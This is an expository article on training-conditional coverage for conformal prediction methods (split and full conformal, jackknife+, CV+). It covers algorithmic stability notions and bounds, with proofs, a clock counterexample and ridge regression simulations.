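# Algorithmic stability and training-conditional guarantees for learned predictors

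## What does a 90% prediction interval promise?

A learning algorithm, which takes a training set and returns a predictor, is stable if changing a few training examples barely changes the predictions. Researchers use algorithmic stability to prove, for instance, that a predictor's error on new data will be close to its error on the training data, or that a prediction interval will contain the true value about as often as intended. Many such guarantees hold only on average over all possible training sets. Stability can turn them into training-conditional guarantees, which hold for most individual training sets.

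A prediction interval is a range that should contain an unknown value with a chosen probability, say 90%. We can illustrate this with a regression problem from the simulations in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2023). Each example pairs a list of features x with a numerical response y. The smallest version has 125 independent standard normal features, and the response is a weighted sum of them plus normal noise with variance 1. The training set holds 500 examples. The learning algorithm is ridge regression, which fits a linear model by minimizing the sum of squared errors plus λ times the squared length of the coefficient vector. Bian and Barber set λ to 0.0001, so the fit is practically ordinary least squares.

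The residual of an example is the distance |y − f(x)| between its response and the prediction. Intervals built from training residuals are too narrow, because the predictor was fitted to the same examples. Suppose we take the 90% quantile of the training residuals (the value that 90% of them do not exceed) and extend the interval that far to either side of each new prediction. In the running example, the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.87 on the training examples and about 1.16 on new ones, so the interval covers only about 78% of new responses instead of 90%.

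### Four ways to build the interval

Better methods work with any learning algorithm and any data distribution. They assume that all examples, old and new, are independent draws from one distribution, or at least that they are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Some also need the algorithm to be symmetric, so that it returns the same predictor whatever the order of the training examples, as ridge regression does. The target miscoverage, α, is the share of new responses that the interval may miss, so α = 0.1 for a 90% interval.

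Split conformal prediction divides the training set, often in half. The algorithm fits a predictor on n₀ examples and computes residuals on the other n₁. The interval is the prediction plus or minus the k-th smallest held-out residual, where k is (1 − α)(n₁ + 1) rounded up. With 250 held-out examples and α = 0.1, k is 226. The new example's residual is exchangeable with the 250 held-out ones, so it is equally likely to take any of the 251 ranks. The probability that it is at most the 226th smallest held-out residual, and so that the interval contains the new outcome, is at least 226/251, just over 90%.

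Full conformal prediction trains on all the data instead of holding some out. To decide whether a candidate value y belongs in the interval for a new x, it adds the pair (x, y) to the training set, refits the predictor on all 501 examples and computes their residuals. The interval includes y if the residual for (x, y) is no larger than the 451st smallest. If y is the true response, the 501 examples are exchangeable and a symmetric algorithm treats them alike, so the ranking argument applies again. The procedure needs a refit for every candidate value at every new example, so 1,000 new examples with a grid of 100 candidates require 100,000 fits, although ridge regression and a few other methods have shortcuts.

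*Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) proposed two compromises. Jackknife+ refits the predictor 500 times, each time leaving out a different example i. Each refit gives a residual Rᵢ on the example left out and a prediction f₋ᵢ(x) for the new example. The interval runs from the 50th smallest of the values f₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ to the 451st smallest of the values f₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ. CV+ does the same but leaves out one of K cross-validation folds at a time, so it needs only K fits.

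For jackknife+, the proven coverage drops from 1 − α to 1 − 2α because each comparison between the new example and a training example uses a different predictor, and the results need not form a consistent ranking. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, compare this to a tournament in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Barber and colleagues also constructed cases in which jackknife+ coverage comes close to 1 − 2α, so the factor of 2 cannot be removed in general. The guarantee for CV+ is lower by at most a further √(2/n). These are worst-case guarantees, and Barber and colleagues report that in practice jackknife+ usually covers about 1 − α and CV+ covers that much or slightly more.

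| Method | Model fits | Examples per fit | Guaranteed average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1 | 250 | 90% |
| Full conformal | 1 per candidate value per new example | 501 | 90% |
| Jackknife+ | 500 | 499 | 80% |
| CV+ with 20 folds | 20 | 475 | about 75% |

The table applies to 500 training examples, an even split for split conformal, and a target of 90%.

### Average coverage and coverage for one training set

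All four guarantees concern marginal coverage, which averages over the new example and over the training set as well. Someone who has collected data and fitted a predictor has one training set, and will use it for every later prediction. The quantity that matters to that person is the miscoverage given the training set D:

α(D) = the probability that a new response falls outside the interval, with D held fixed.

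This number varies from one training set to another, and a marginal guarantee of 90% requires only that its mean satisfy E[α(D)] ≤ 0.1. Bian and Barber point out that this is a weak constraint. Suppose a thousand teams each collect their own 500 examples. If 900 of them get intervals that always contain the response and 100 get intervals that never do, average coverage is exactly 90%. A trivial rule achieves this for every distribution. After training, we roll a ten-sided die once. If it shows a 1, we return the empty set for all new examples, and otherwise we return the whole number line.

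Nothing worse than that can happen at the extreme. By Markov's inequality, an average miscoverage of 10% means that at most one training set in ten can have miscoverage of 100%, and at most one in five can have 50% or more. Few users of a "90% interval" would settle for that. A training-conditional guarantee has two parameters:

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of D, α(D) ≤ α + a small excess.

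Here δ is the failure probability, the allowed chance of drawing a training set for which the bound on miscoverage does not hold. Bian and Barber trace this kind of guarantee to work on tolerance limits by Samuel Wilks and Abraham Wald in the early 1940s.

Fixing the training set does not fix the new example's features. Even when α(D) is 10% for every training set, it is an average over new examples and can hide large differences between groups. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, describes a method with a 5% error rate that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women. A user might want coverage of 1 − α at each feature value separately. If the features take only a few values, calibrating separately for each value achieves this. For continuous features, Vovk proved that any method with this property under every distribution must return sets of infinite length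 with probability at least 1 − α, at almost every feature value. Weaker guarantees are still possible. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, uses Markov's inequality and a related inequality to derive probabilistic lower bounds on coverage given the features. No comparable impossibility result applies to conditioning on the training set.

### Vovk's bound for split conformal

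Split conformal has a training-conditional guarantee with no assumption about the algorithm, which need not even be symmetric. Vovk proved that for independent draws from any distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ,

α(D) ≤ α + √( log(1/δ) / (2n₁) ),

where n₁ is the number of held-out examples and log is the natural logarithm. With 500 held-out examples and δ = 0.05 the excess is √(3.00/1000), about 5.5 percentage points. So for at least 95% of training sets, a nominal 90% interval covers at least 84.5% of new responses.

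The proof rests on one observation. Once the predictor is fixed, the held-out residuals are independent draws from the same distribution as the residual of a new example, because the held-out examples played no part in the fitting. The rest is counting (for residuals without ties):

1. The half-width of the interval is the k-th smallest held-out residual, with k at least (1 − α)n₁.
2. Let r be the half-width at which miscoverage would be exactly α + Δ. A new residual falls below r with probability 1 − α − Δ.
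3. Miscoverage exceeds α + Δ only if the interval's half-width is below r, which requires at least k held-out residuals below r.
4. The expected number below r is (1 − α − Δ)n₁, so the actual number would have to exceed its expectation by at least Δn₁. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded variables, this has probability at most exp(−2n₁Δ²).
5. Setting that probability equal to δ and solving for Δ gives the bound.

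Hoeffding's inequality is loose here. In the example with 500 held-out residuals and Δ = 0.055, step 3 requires 451 residuals below r, when the expected number is about 423 and the standard deviation is about 8. This happens far less often than one time in twenty. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution. When there are no ties and (1 − α)(n₁ + 1) is a whole number, coverage given the training set follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n₁ + 1) and α(n₁ + 1); otherwise that distribution is a lower bound. For 500 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, using the Beta distribution reduces the excess from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.3.

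A user who wants miscoverage of at most 10% can run the method at a stricter level. With Vovk's bound, δ = 0.05 and 500 held-out examples, that level is 4.5%. With fewer than 150 held-out examples, the required level would be below zero, so this approach doesn't work.

Exchangeability guarantees marginal coverage, but not coverage given the training set. For example, suppose we draw examples without replacement from a pool that contains just one more example than the training set. The draws are exchangeable, but the training set determines the remaining example, so coverage given the training set is either 0% or 100%. More generally, Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the guarantee can fail because, without independence, the quantiles of the held-out residuals need not settle near the true quantiles.

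Split conformal fits the predictor on only part of the data, which can widen the intervals. Liang and Barber (2025), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, mention an even split as a common choice. For least squares in the running example, the expected squared error on a new example is 1 + d/(N − d − 1), with d features and N examples used for fitting. A 90% interval around a predictor fitted on all 500 examples needs a half-width of about 1.90. After an even split, with 250 examples for fitting, it needs about 2.33, which is 23% wider. Fitting on 450 and holding out 50 reduces the half-width to about 1.94, but the excess in Vovk's bound grows to 17 percentage points. Full conformal and jackknife+ use nearly all the data in every fit, but without a further assumption they have no counterpart to Vovk's bound.

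### The generalisation gap

The distinction between an average over training sets and an individual training set also arises for prediction error. A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is, such as the squared error. The generalisation gap of a trained predictor is its expected loss on new data minus its average loss on its own training data. In the running example with squared error, the expected loss on new data is about 1.33 and the average training loss is about 0.75, so the gap is typically near 0.58.

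A bound on the expected gap has the weakness of marginal coverage. As Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, note, it does not guarantee a small gap for single training samples. Large gaps of opposite sign can even cancel in the mean. Theorists therefore look for bounds of the form

with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, gap ≤ some small quantity,

and for losses between 0 and M that quantity usually contains a term proportional to M√(log(1/δ)/n), which depends on δ and the sample size just as the excess in Vovk's bound does. The resemblance is no accident. Miscoverage is itself an expected loss, for a loss of 1 when the interval misses and 0 when it does not, and for any predictor chosen in advance the losses on n examples are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. A trained predictor depends on the same examples that supply its training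 loss. The independence that made Vovk's proof work is then missing, and a bound on the gap needs some other way to limit how much the predictor depends on any one example.

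## Why can coverage fail on the training set in hand?

Full conformal and jackknife+ use every training example both to fit predictors and to compute a residual, so the residuals depend on one another. In jackknife+, example 7 helps fit the predictor that produces example 12's residual, and vice versa. In full conformal, a single predictor fitted to all 501 examples produces all 501 residuals.

The ranking argument for marginal coverage still applies here, but Vovk's proof for split conformal does not, because it relies on independent residuals. Dependent residuals can all be too small at once, and a larger training set does not necessarily prevent this. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) attributes the failure of full conformal to its "reliance on individual examples".

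### The impossibility theorem

Bian and Barber proved that this dependence can do about as much damage as the marginal guarantee of full conformal permits. Their theorem applies when the features are non-atomic, meaning that no single feature value has positive probability. One continuous feature is enough for that. For any such distribution and any n ≥ 2, there is a symmetric learning algorithm for which full conformal satisfies

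P( α(D) ≥ 1 − 1/n² ) ≥ α − 6√(log n / n).

The same statement holds for jackknife+, with a different algorithm. As n grows, the right-hand side approaches α, so with a 90% target, nearly one training set in ten can produce intervals that miss almost every new response.

The theorem lets an adversary choose the algorithm after seeing the distribution. It therefore rules out a guarantee for all symmetric algorithms, but it doesn't imply that ridge regression or any other familiar method fails. The formula is also loose, because the construction behind the theorem makes coverage fail at much smaller sample sizes than the formula indicates. For α = 0.1, the right-hand side is negative until n reaches about 38,000, and it is 7.8% at a million examples.

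### A clock that one example can turn

This example has n = 500 training examples and a 90% coverage target. We divide the feature space into 100 regions, numbered 0 to 99, that are equally likely to contain a new example. A clock has 100 positions, also numbered 0 to 99, and its hand starts at 0. Each training example moves the hand forward by its region number, so the hand ends at the remainder when the sum of the region numbers is divided by 100. We call positions 0 to 4 the bad arc. We also choose a value B so large that the probability of a response exceeding it in absolute value is at most 1/n², or 1 in 250,000.

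To predict at x, the algorithm for full conformal adds up the region numbers of all the examples it was given, subtracts the region number of x, and checks where the hand points. The algorithm predicts 2B if the hand is in the bad arc and 0 otherwise. The order of the examples doesn't affect the sum, so the algorithm is symmetric.

1. Full conformal adds the new example to the training set, so the sum includes its region number. The algorithm subtracts that number again when it predicts for the new example. Only the sum over the 500 training examples remains, and the hand has the same position for every new example and every candidate value.
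2. That position is equally likely to be any of the 100. For 5% of training sets it lies in the bad arc, and the algorithm predicts 2B for every new example.
3. For a training example, the algorithm subtracts that example's own region number. The 500 region numbers are spread around the clock, so only about 25 training examples get the prediction 2B. At least 451 get the prediction 0, and their residuals are below B.
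4. The 451st smallest residual is therefore below B as well. A candidate value enters the interval only if it is less than B away from 2B, so the whole interval lies above B, where there are almost no responses.

Steps 3 and 4 can fail if too many region numbers cluster together or a training response exceeds B, but fewer than 0.3% of training sets have either problem. So with 500 examples, at least 4.7% of training sets give intervals that miss almost all responses. For nearly all the others, the prediction for new examples is 0 and the interval covers about 95% of responses, which brings average coverage to 90%, as the marginal guarantee requires.

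Changing a single training example can switch between these two cases. Suppose the region numbers of the training set add up to 24,703. The hand is then at 3, and coverage is close to zero. If we replace one example from region 20 with one from region 60, the sum becomes 24,743, the hand moves to 43, and coverage rises to about 95%. Bian and Barber widen the bad arc towards a share α of the clock as n grows, to get closer to the full 10% of failures.

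For jackknife+, the algorithm adds the region number of x to the sum instead of subtracting it, and predicts 0 if the result is in the bad arc and 2B otherwise. When jackknife+ leaves out an example and then predicts its response, adding its region number restores the sum over all 500. For 5% of training sets that sum is in the bad arc, so all 500 leave-one-out predictions are 0 and, unless a response exceeds B, all 500 residuals are below B. For a new example, each sum omits a different training example, so the sums are scattered and at least 451 of the 500 predictions are 2B. The interval again lies entirely above B, but an analyst who checked the leave-one-out errors would see no sign of the problem.

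Angelopoulos and colleagues give a shorter version of the proof for full conformal. They replace the residual with a general score that is either 0 or 1, which removes the need for B and makes the miscoverage exactly 100%. They also note that a guarantee may be possible when the features are discrete.

### Ridge regression with a near-zero penalty

Bian and Barber call their counterexamples "extremely unrealistic", and they ran a simulation to test whether coverage also varies this much with an ordinary algorithm. The running example comes from this simulation, which repeats the regression problem with 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 features. The true coefficient vector points in a random direction and has length √10, so the signal has ten times the variance of the noise. For each number of features, they drew 200 training sets, built 90% intervals with all four methods, and estimated the miscoverage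 of each training set from 1,000 new examples. Each estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point.

| Method | Examples per fit | Miscoverage with 125, 250 or 1,000 features | Miscoverage with 500 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 250 | near 10% | near 10% |
| Full conformal | 501 | near 10% | highly variable, often well above 10% |
| Jackknife+ | 499 | near 10% | highly variable, often well above 10% |
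| CV+ with 20 folds | 475 | near 10% | consistently far below 10% |

With 500 features, full conformal and jackknife+ had miscoverage substantially above 10% on what Bian and Barber describe as "a large fraction of the trials". The marginal guarantees still hold because they average over training sets. For full conformal, training sets with miscoverage above 10% must therefore be offset by others below 10%.

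Ordinary least squares is most erratic when the number of features is close to the number of examples. With far more examples than features, the noise in the responses largely averages out. With far fewer, many coefficient vectors fit the training data exactly, and a tiny ridge penalty selects one that is nearly the shortest, which keeps the coefficients moderate. When the two numbers are about equal, there is roughly one exact fit, and the algorithm returns it even though it also fits the noise.

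The trouble comes from combinations of features that hardly vary in the training set. In a table of 500 examples and 500 independent normal features, each feature's column has a length of about 22, but some weighted combination of the columns, with squared weights adding up to 1, typically has a length of only about 0.02. To estimate the coefficient of that combination, least squares divides noise with a standard deviation of 1 by 0.02, so the estimate can easily be off by 40. In a new example, the combination varies as much as any single feature, so the error in its coefficient causes a large error in the prediction. Changing a few training examples changes which combination is nearly constant, which changes the predictions. The penalty of 0.0001 is too small to prevent this. With a penalty of 0.1, *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions*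 (2025) reports nearly exact training-conditional coverage for full conformal at every number of features tried.

Inaccurate predictions alone don't cause the failure. With 1,000 features, the expected squared error on a new example is about 7.0, compared with 1.33 for 125 features, because 500 examples can identify only half of the signal. Yet full conformal and jackknife+ had miscoverage near 10% with 1,000 features. Split conformal fits on 250 examples, so its predictor is unstable with 250 features, but its coverage held there too. When the predictor is bad, its held-out residuals are large, which widens the interval.

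In earlier simulations of least squares, Barber and colleagues found that the plain jackknife had extremely poor average coverage in the same regime, when the number of examples was close to the number of features. The plain jackknife centres its interval on the predictor fitted to all the data. Jackknife+ fixes the average coverage, but Bian and Barber showed that coverage can still be poor for individual training sets.

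### A guarantee for CV+

CV+ does have a training-conditional guarantee. With K folds of m examples each, Bian and Barber proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

α(D) ≤ 2α + √( 2 log(K/δ) / m ).

This holds for any distribution of independent examples and any algorithm, including randomised and asymmetric ones. The proof applies the split conformal argument to each fold and then combines the folds:

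1. Take one fold and the predictor fitted without it. Given the other folds, the m residuals in this fold are independent, just like the held-out residuals in split conformal.
2. For a new example, let pₖ be the share of residuals in fold k that are at least as large as the new example's residual under the same predictor. Let pₖ* be the corresponding probability for a fresh draw from the distribution. With the training set fixed, pₖ* is a valid p-value, which means that it is at most t with probability at most t, for every t.
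3. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the distance between observed and true frequencies at all levels at once, pₖ* exceeds pₖ by more than Δ somewhere with probability at most exp(−2mΔ²). The probability that this happens in any of the K folds is at most K exp(−2mΔ²). Setting that equal to δ gives Δ = √(log(K/δ)/(2m)).
4. CV+ misses the new response only if the average of the pₖ is at most α. Outside the exceptional training sets of step 3, the average of the pₖ* is then at most α + Δ.
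5. An average of valid p-values is at most t with probability at most 2t, however strongly they depend on one another. Miscoverage is therefore at most 2α + 2Δ, which is the bound.

*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (Cheng, Liang and Barber, 2026) gives a short proof of the factor of 2 in step 5. The proof uses the function g(p) = max(0, 2 − p/t). This function is never negative and is at least 1 whenever p ≤ t, so the probability that the average p-value is at most t is no larger than the expected value of g at that average. Because g is convex, its value at the average is no larger than the average of its values at the individual p-values. Because g never increases, its expected value at a valid p-value is no larger than its expected value at a uniform variable on [0, 1], which is at most 2t.

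In the simulation, K is 20 and each fold has 25 examples. For δ = 0.05, the added term is √(2 × 5.99/25), or about 0.69, and the bound on miscoverage is 0.2 + 0.69 = 0.89. This guarantees only that the intervals cover at least 11% of new responses, while the method actually covered about 90% or more. For δ below about 0.7%, the bound exceeds 1 and is vacuous. With 20 folds and δ = 0.05, reducing the added term to 5 percentage points would take about 96,000 examples.

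| Folds | Examples per fold | Examples per fit | Bound on miscoverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 250 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 100 | 400 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 50 | 450 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 25 | 475 | 0.89 |
| 500 (jackknife+) | 1 | 499 | 4.49 |

The table is for 500 examples, a 90% target and δ = 0.05. Fewer folds give a better bound but leave less data for each fit. Even with two folds, the bound is weaker than Vovk's for split conformal, which is 0.18 with 250 held-out examples. With one example per fold, CV+ is jackknife+ and the bound is vacuous, as the impossibility theorem implies it must be for large n.

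The bound is so loose partly because it treats each fold as a separate calibration set of 25 residuals. If the 20 predictors are nearly the same, their p-values nearly agree, and the folds together behave much like one calibration set of 500. The bound doesn't reflect this because its proof makes no assumption about how similar the predictors are.

The averaging in step 4 also suggests why CV+ was so conservative with 500 features. When the 20 predictors disagree strongly, a new response can have a small p-value under some of them and a larger one under others, which pulls the average towards the middle. If the p-values were independent, their average would have mean 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.065, and it would almost never fall to 0.1. In the simulation, any two predictors share 450 of their 475 training examples, so the p-values are far from independent, but partial disagreement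 still pulls the average towards the middle.

### Is stability the missing condition?

Reusing data does not by itself rule out a training-conditional guarantee. Cheng and colleagues study data that arrive one example at a time. Their method, rolling conformal prediction, computes each example's residual with a predictor fitted only to earlier examples, and then adds the example to the training data. To test a candidate value for a new example, it compares the new example with each of the n old ones, using the predictor that was current when the old one arrived. Every example serves for both calibration and fitting, yet for independent examples and any training procedure, with probability at least 1 − δ,

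α(D) ≤ 2α + √( 2 log(1/δ) / (α²(n + 1)) ).

Unlike in jackknife+, an example can affect later residuals but not earlier ones, so the circular dependence that the clock relies on can't arise. However, the bound needs a great deal of data to be useful. With 500 examples, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.29, which is vacuous because it exceeds 1. The added term falls to 5 percentage points only at about 240,000 examples.

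Full conformal and jackknife+ need some assumption about the algorithm or the distribution to guarantee training-conditional coverage. Bian and Barber found that both methods failed in their simulation exactly where ridge regression was unstable, and they suggested that stability "could potentially be sufficient" for training-conditional coverage. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms* (2024) describes this as a conjecture that stability is needed, which is a stronger claim than theirs.

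The condition they had in mind is that leaving out one training example rarely changes the prediction for a new example by more than a small amount. The clock algorithms violate this condition. Leaving out a random example moves the hand to a random position, so with a bad arc of 5%, the prediction jumps between 0 and 2B about 9.5% of the time. Jumps this infrequent are enough to ruin coverage for nearly 5% of training sets. Liang and Barber later proved that a suitable form of stability is sufficient for both methods.

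## How is a predictor's sensitivity to its training data measured?

A proof needs stability as a number, and researchers have defined that number in many ways. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, describe the usual approach in statistics, which is to delete or resample a small part of the training data and see how much the output changes. That leaves four choices:

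- the data: the worst possible data set, or an average over random ones
- the change: adding, removing or replacing examples
- the size of the change: one example, or some larger number m
- the test point at which we compare the two predictors: a new point, or a training example

Some definitions also compare the losses of the two predictors instead of their predictions.

| Notion | Data | Change | Test point | Compares |
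|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform stability | worst case | remove or replace 1 | any point | losses or predictions |
| Hypothesis stability | average | remove 1 | new | losses |
| Pointwise hypothesis stability | average | remove 1 | the removed example | losses |
| Out-of-sample (m,n)-stability, β_out | average | add m to n | new | predictions |
| In-sample (m,n)-stability, β_in | average | add m to n | an example in both training sets | predictions |
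| Swap-stability | average | replace m of n | new, or in both training sets | predictions |

### Worst-case and average stability

The first three notions come from Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, who adapted hypothesis stability from earlier work. Let f be the predictor fitted to all n examples and f₋ᵢ the predictor fitted without example i. An algorithm has hypothesis stability β if, for every i,

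E| loss of f on z − loss of f₋ᵢ on z | ≤ β,

where z is a new example and the expectation is over both z and the training set. Uniform stability has no expectation. The change in loss must be at most β for every training set, every removed example and every z, including combinations that would almost never occur.

The average and worst-case sensitivity of the nearest-neighbour rule can differ greatly. The rule predicts the response of the training example whose features are closest to x. Suppose the features are continuous and the responses are fair coin flips, +1 or −1, unrelated to the features. If we remove one of 101 examples, the prediction at a new point can change only if the removed example was the nearest neighbour, which has probability 1/101. If it was, the next neighbour has the opposite label half the time, which changes the prediction by 2, so the average change is 1/101, or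 about 0.0099. In the worst case, the test point lies right next to the removed example and the next neighbour has the opposite label. The prediction then changes by 2, the largest change possible, however many training examples there are.

Replacing a training example is the same as removing it and adding a new one, so if removing any one example changes a prediction by at most β, replacing one changes it by at most 2β. The uniform stability constant u is the largest change in a prediction that replacing one training example can cause, across all data sets and test points.

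Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026), in *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, study an intermediate notion of stability that takes the worst data set but averages over which example to drop. Uniform stability implies it. They found that the two requirements are about equally demanding at a given accuracy when estimating the mean of bounded data, but that uniform stability is much harder to achieve for heavy-tailed data. None of these numbers measures accuracy. They also point out that an algorithm that always returns the same constant is perfectly stable, even though it is useless for estimation.

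### Stability of the loss and of the prediction

Bounds on the generalisation gap need a stable loss, while the coverage results for prediction intervals assume stable predictions. Stable predictions imply a stable loss if the loss is Lipschitz. A loss is L-Lipschitz if moving the prediction by some amount changes the loss by at most L times that amount. If the predictions have uniform stability constant u, the constant for the loss is at most L·u. For absolute error, L is 1. Squared error gets steeper as the error grows, so it has no finite L in general, but if all responses and predictions lie between −B and B, L = 4B works. The same argument applies to average changes, and *On the Stability and Generalization of Triplet Learning* (2023) lists both versions.

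Stability of the loss doesn't always imply stability of the prediction, because the loss may depend on only part of what the predictor returns. Suppose a classifier uses only the sign of its output, and its loss is 1 for a wrong sign and 0 for a correct one. The loss stays the same if the output moves from 1 to 1,000. It can jump from 0 to 1 if the output moves from 0.01 to −0.01, so this loss isn't Lipschitz. Bousquet and Elisseeff observe that the uniform stability constant for this loss can only be 0 or 1, and that it is 0 only for an algorithm that always returns the same classifier.

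Their remedy is a loss that falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the output moves from zero to γ on the correct side. Its slope is 1/γ, so changing the output by at most β changes the loss by at most β/γ. Miscoverage jumps between 0 and 1 like the sign loss, so uniform stability of the miscoverage loss is equally useless for prediction intervals.

### Adding m examples

Liang and Barber define (m,n)-stability by adding examples. Draw n + m independent examples from the data distribution, fit fₙ to the first n and fit fₙ₊ₘ to all of them. Then

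β_out(m,n) = E| fₙ(X) − fₙ₊ₘ(X) |,

where X holds the features of a new example that neither predictor was fitted to, and

β_in(m,n) = E| fₙ(X₁) − fₙ₊ₘ(X₁) |,

where X₁ belongs to the first training example, which both predictors were fitted to.

The theorem for jackknife+ uses β_out because jackknife+ predicts only for examples left out of the fit, and the theorem for full conformal uses β_in because full conformal predicts only for examples included in it. Neither quantity bounds the other. With continuous features, an algorithm that memorises its training responses and predicts erratically everywhere else can have a small β_in and a large β_out. The reverse can hold for one that predicts zero everywhere except at its training points, where it is erratic.

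Uniform stability depends on the algorithm and the range of data allowed, while (m,n)-stability also depends on how the data are distributed. This makes (m,n)-stability a weaker assumption, but *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms* argues that it is unclear how to evaluate it for practical models. The 2025 version of Liang and Barber's paper gives bounds for nearest neighbours, ridge regression and bagging, which averages predictors fitted to random subsets of the data.

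### Replacing m examples

Swap-stability compares predictors fit to two training sets of the same size. We fit a predictor to n examples, replace m of them with fresh draws, refit, and take the expected change in the prediction. As with (m,n)-stability, the test point can be new or one that both training sets share.

Swap-stability is at most twice (m,n)-stability. Suppose we fit a third predictor to all n + m examples, the n originals and the m replacements. The original training set and the one with replacements are each this larger set minus m examples. Because the algorithm is symmetric, each of their predictors differs from the third by β_out(m,n) on average, so they differ from each other by at most 2β_out(m,n) on average. The same argument works for β_in.

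The converse does not hold, since an algorithm can have small swap-stability and large (m,n)-stability. Liang and Barber consider an algorithm that predicts n, the size of its training set, at every point, whatever the data. Replacing examples never changes the prediction, so swap-stability is 0. Adding m examples changes the prediction from n to n + m, so (m,n)-stability is m.

This difference does not matter for coverage. Jackknife+ fits predictors only to sets of n − 1 examples, so the algorithm's behavior on larger sets does not affect the interval. Liang and Barber show that their guarantees for jackknife+ and full conformal hold with swap-stability in place of (m,n)-stability. Their proof for jackknife+ constructs an algorithm that agrees with the real one at size n − 1 and, for larger training sets, averages the real algorithm's predictions over all subsets of size n − 1. *Uncertainty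 quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic stability* (2023) also finds that swap-stability is enough for a large-sample guarantee for jackknife+, and adds that the evidence so far suggests little practical difference between the two conditions.

### The probability of a large change

An expected change of 0.01 could mean that every prediction moves by 0.01, or that one in a hundred moves by 1. Some definitions therefore use separate numbers for the size of a change and its probability. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, call an algorithm stable if removing one training example changes the prediction at a new point by more than ε with probability at most ν (they write δ). The nearest-neighbour rule satisfies this with ε = 0 and ν = 1/n.

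If the expected change is b, Markov's inequality implies that the change is ε or more with probability at most b/ε. Conversely, if the change is ε or more with probability at most ν, and all predictions lie between 0 and 1, the expected change is at most ε + ν. This second bound fails for unbounded predictions. Leaving out an example changes the clock algorithm's prediction by 2B about 9.5% of the time, and increasing B raises the expected change without limit but doesn't affect how often the prediction changes. Liang and Barber also prove their coverage theorems under the probability version, which suits responses with no upper limit.

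### When only one training set contains the test point

In the remaining case, the test point belongs to one training set but not the other:

E| fₙ(Xₙ₊₁) − fₙ₊₁(Xₙ₊₁) |.

Pointwise hypothesis stability measures a predictor's sensitivity to its training data in terms of the loss. Barber and colleagues use "in-sample stability" for the case where only one of the two training sets contains the point being predicted, whereas Liang and Barber use it for the case where both do.

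The mixed quantity can be large even when β_out and β_in are both small. When the nearest-neighbour rule is trained on 100 examples with coin-flip labels, adding one example gives β_out = 1/101. β_in is 0 because each training example is its own nearest neighbour before and after the addition. At the added example, however, the prediction switches from a neighbour's label to the example's own. These two labels differ by 2 half the time, so the mixed quantity is 1 for any n.

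Ordinary regression has the same problem in a milder form. In the running example with 500 examples and 125 features, ridge regression is practically least squares. Removing one example changes the prediction by an average of about 0.019 at a new point and 0.014 at another training example, but 0.23 at the removed example itself. For least squares, this last change equals the leave-one-out residual times the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly an example's response affects its own fitted value. The average leverage is the number of features divided by the number of examples, here 0.25, so a training residual is typically about 75% of the corresponding leave-one-out residual. This is why the errors had a standard deviation of 0.87 on the training examples and 1.16 on new ones.

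If the mixed quantity were small, we could build intervals directly from training residuals. Barber and colleagues proved this for average coverage. Suppose that removing an example changes the prediction by more than ε with probability at most ν, both at a new point and at the removed example. Then the interval built from training residuals, widened by 2ε on each side, has average coverage of at least 1 − α − 4√ν. Because of the square root, ν must be below 0.00016 to lose at most 5 percentage points. Liang and Barber note that the mixed quantity is typically large for most regression algorithms, which is why conformal and cross-validation methods are needed. In extreme cases, such as least squares with at least as many features as examples, all training residuals are zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

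### The chaining bound

Most earlier work changes one example at a time. To get from there to m examples, Liang and Barber prove that

β_out(m,n) ≤ β_out(1,n) + β_out(1,n+1) + … + β_out(1,n+m−1).

The proof adds the examples one by one:

1. Draw n + m independent examples, and for each k from n to n + m, let fₖ be the predictor fitted to the first k.
2. At any point x, the total change is at most the sum of the individual changes, by the triangle inequality: |fₙ(x) − fₙ₊ₘ(x)| is at most the sum of |fₖ(x) − fₖ₊₁(x)| for k from n to n + m − 1.
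3. Take x to be the features of a new example and take expectations on both sides. The expectation of |fₖ(X) − fₖ₊₁(X)| is β_out(1,k) by definition, which gives the bound.

For in-sample stability, we instead use X₁, which belongs to every training set in the sequence. For swap-stability, we replace the m examples one at a time. The training set then always has n examples, so each replacement produces a change of the same expected size, and the swap-stability for m examples is at most m times the swap-stability for one.

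Changing more examples usually changes the prediction more. For swap-stability, Liang and Barber prove that the expected change never decreases as m grows. For (m,n)-stability, there are artificial exceptions. For example, if an algorithm predicts 0 when n is even and a constant C when n is odd, its prediction changes by C when we add one example and stays the same when we add two.

### Which notion implies which

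Error stability is weaker than hypothesis stability because it compares only the expected losses of the two predictors. For example, if the labels are coin flips, an algorithm might switch between predicting +1 everywhere and −1 everywhere. The expected absolute error is 1 either way, so error stability is perfect even though the loss on every example changes. *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (2025) uses this notion, under the name loss stability, to study cross-validation that leaves out m examples at a time.

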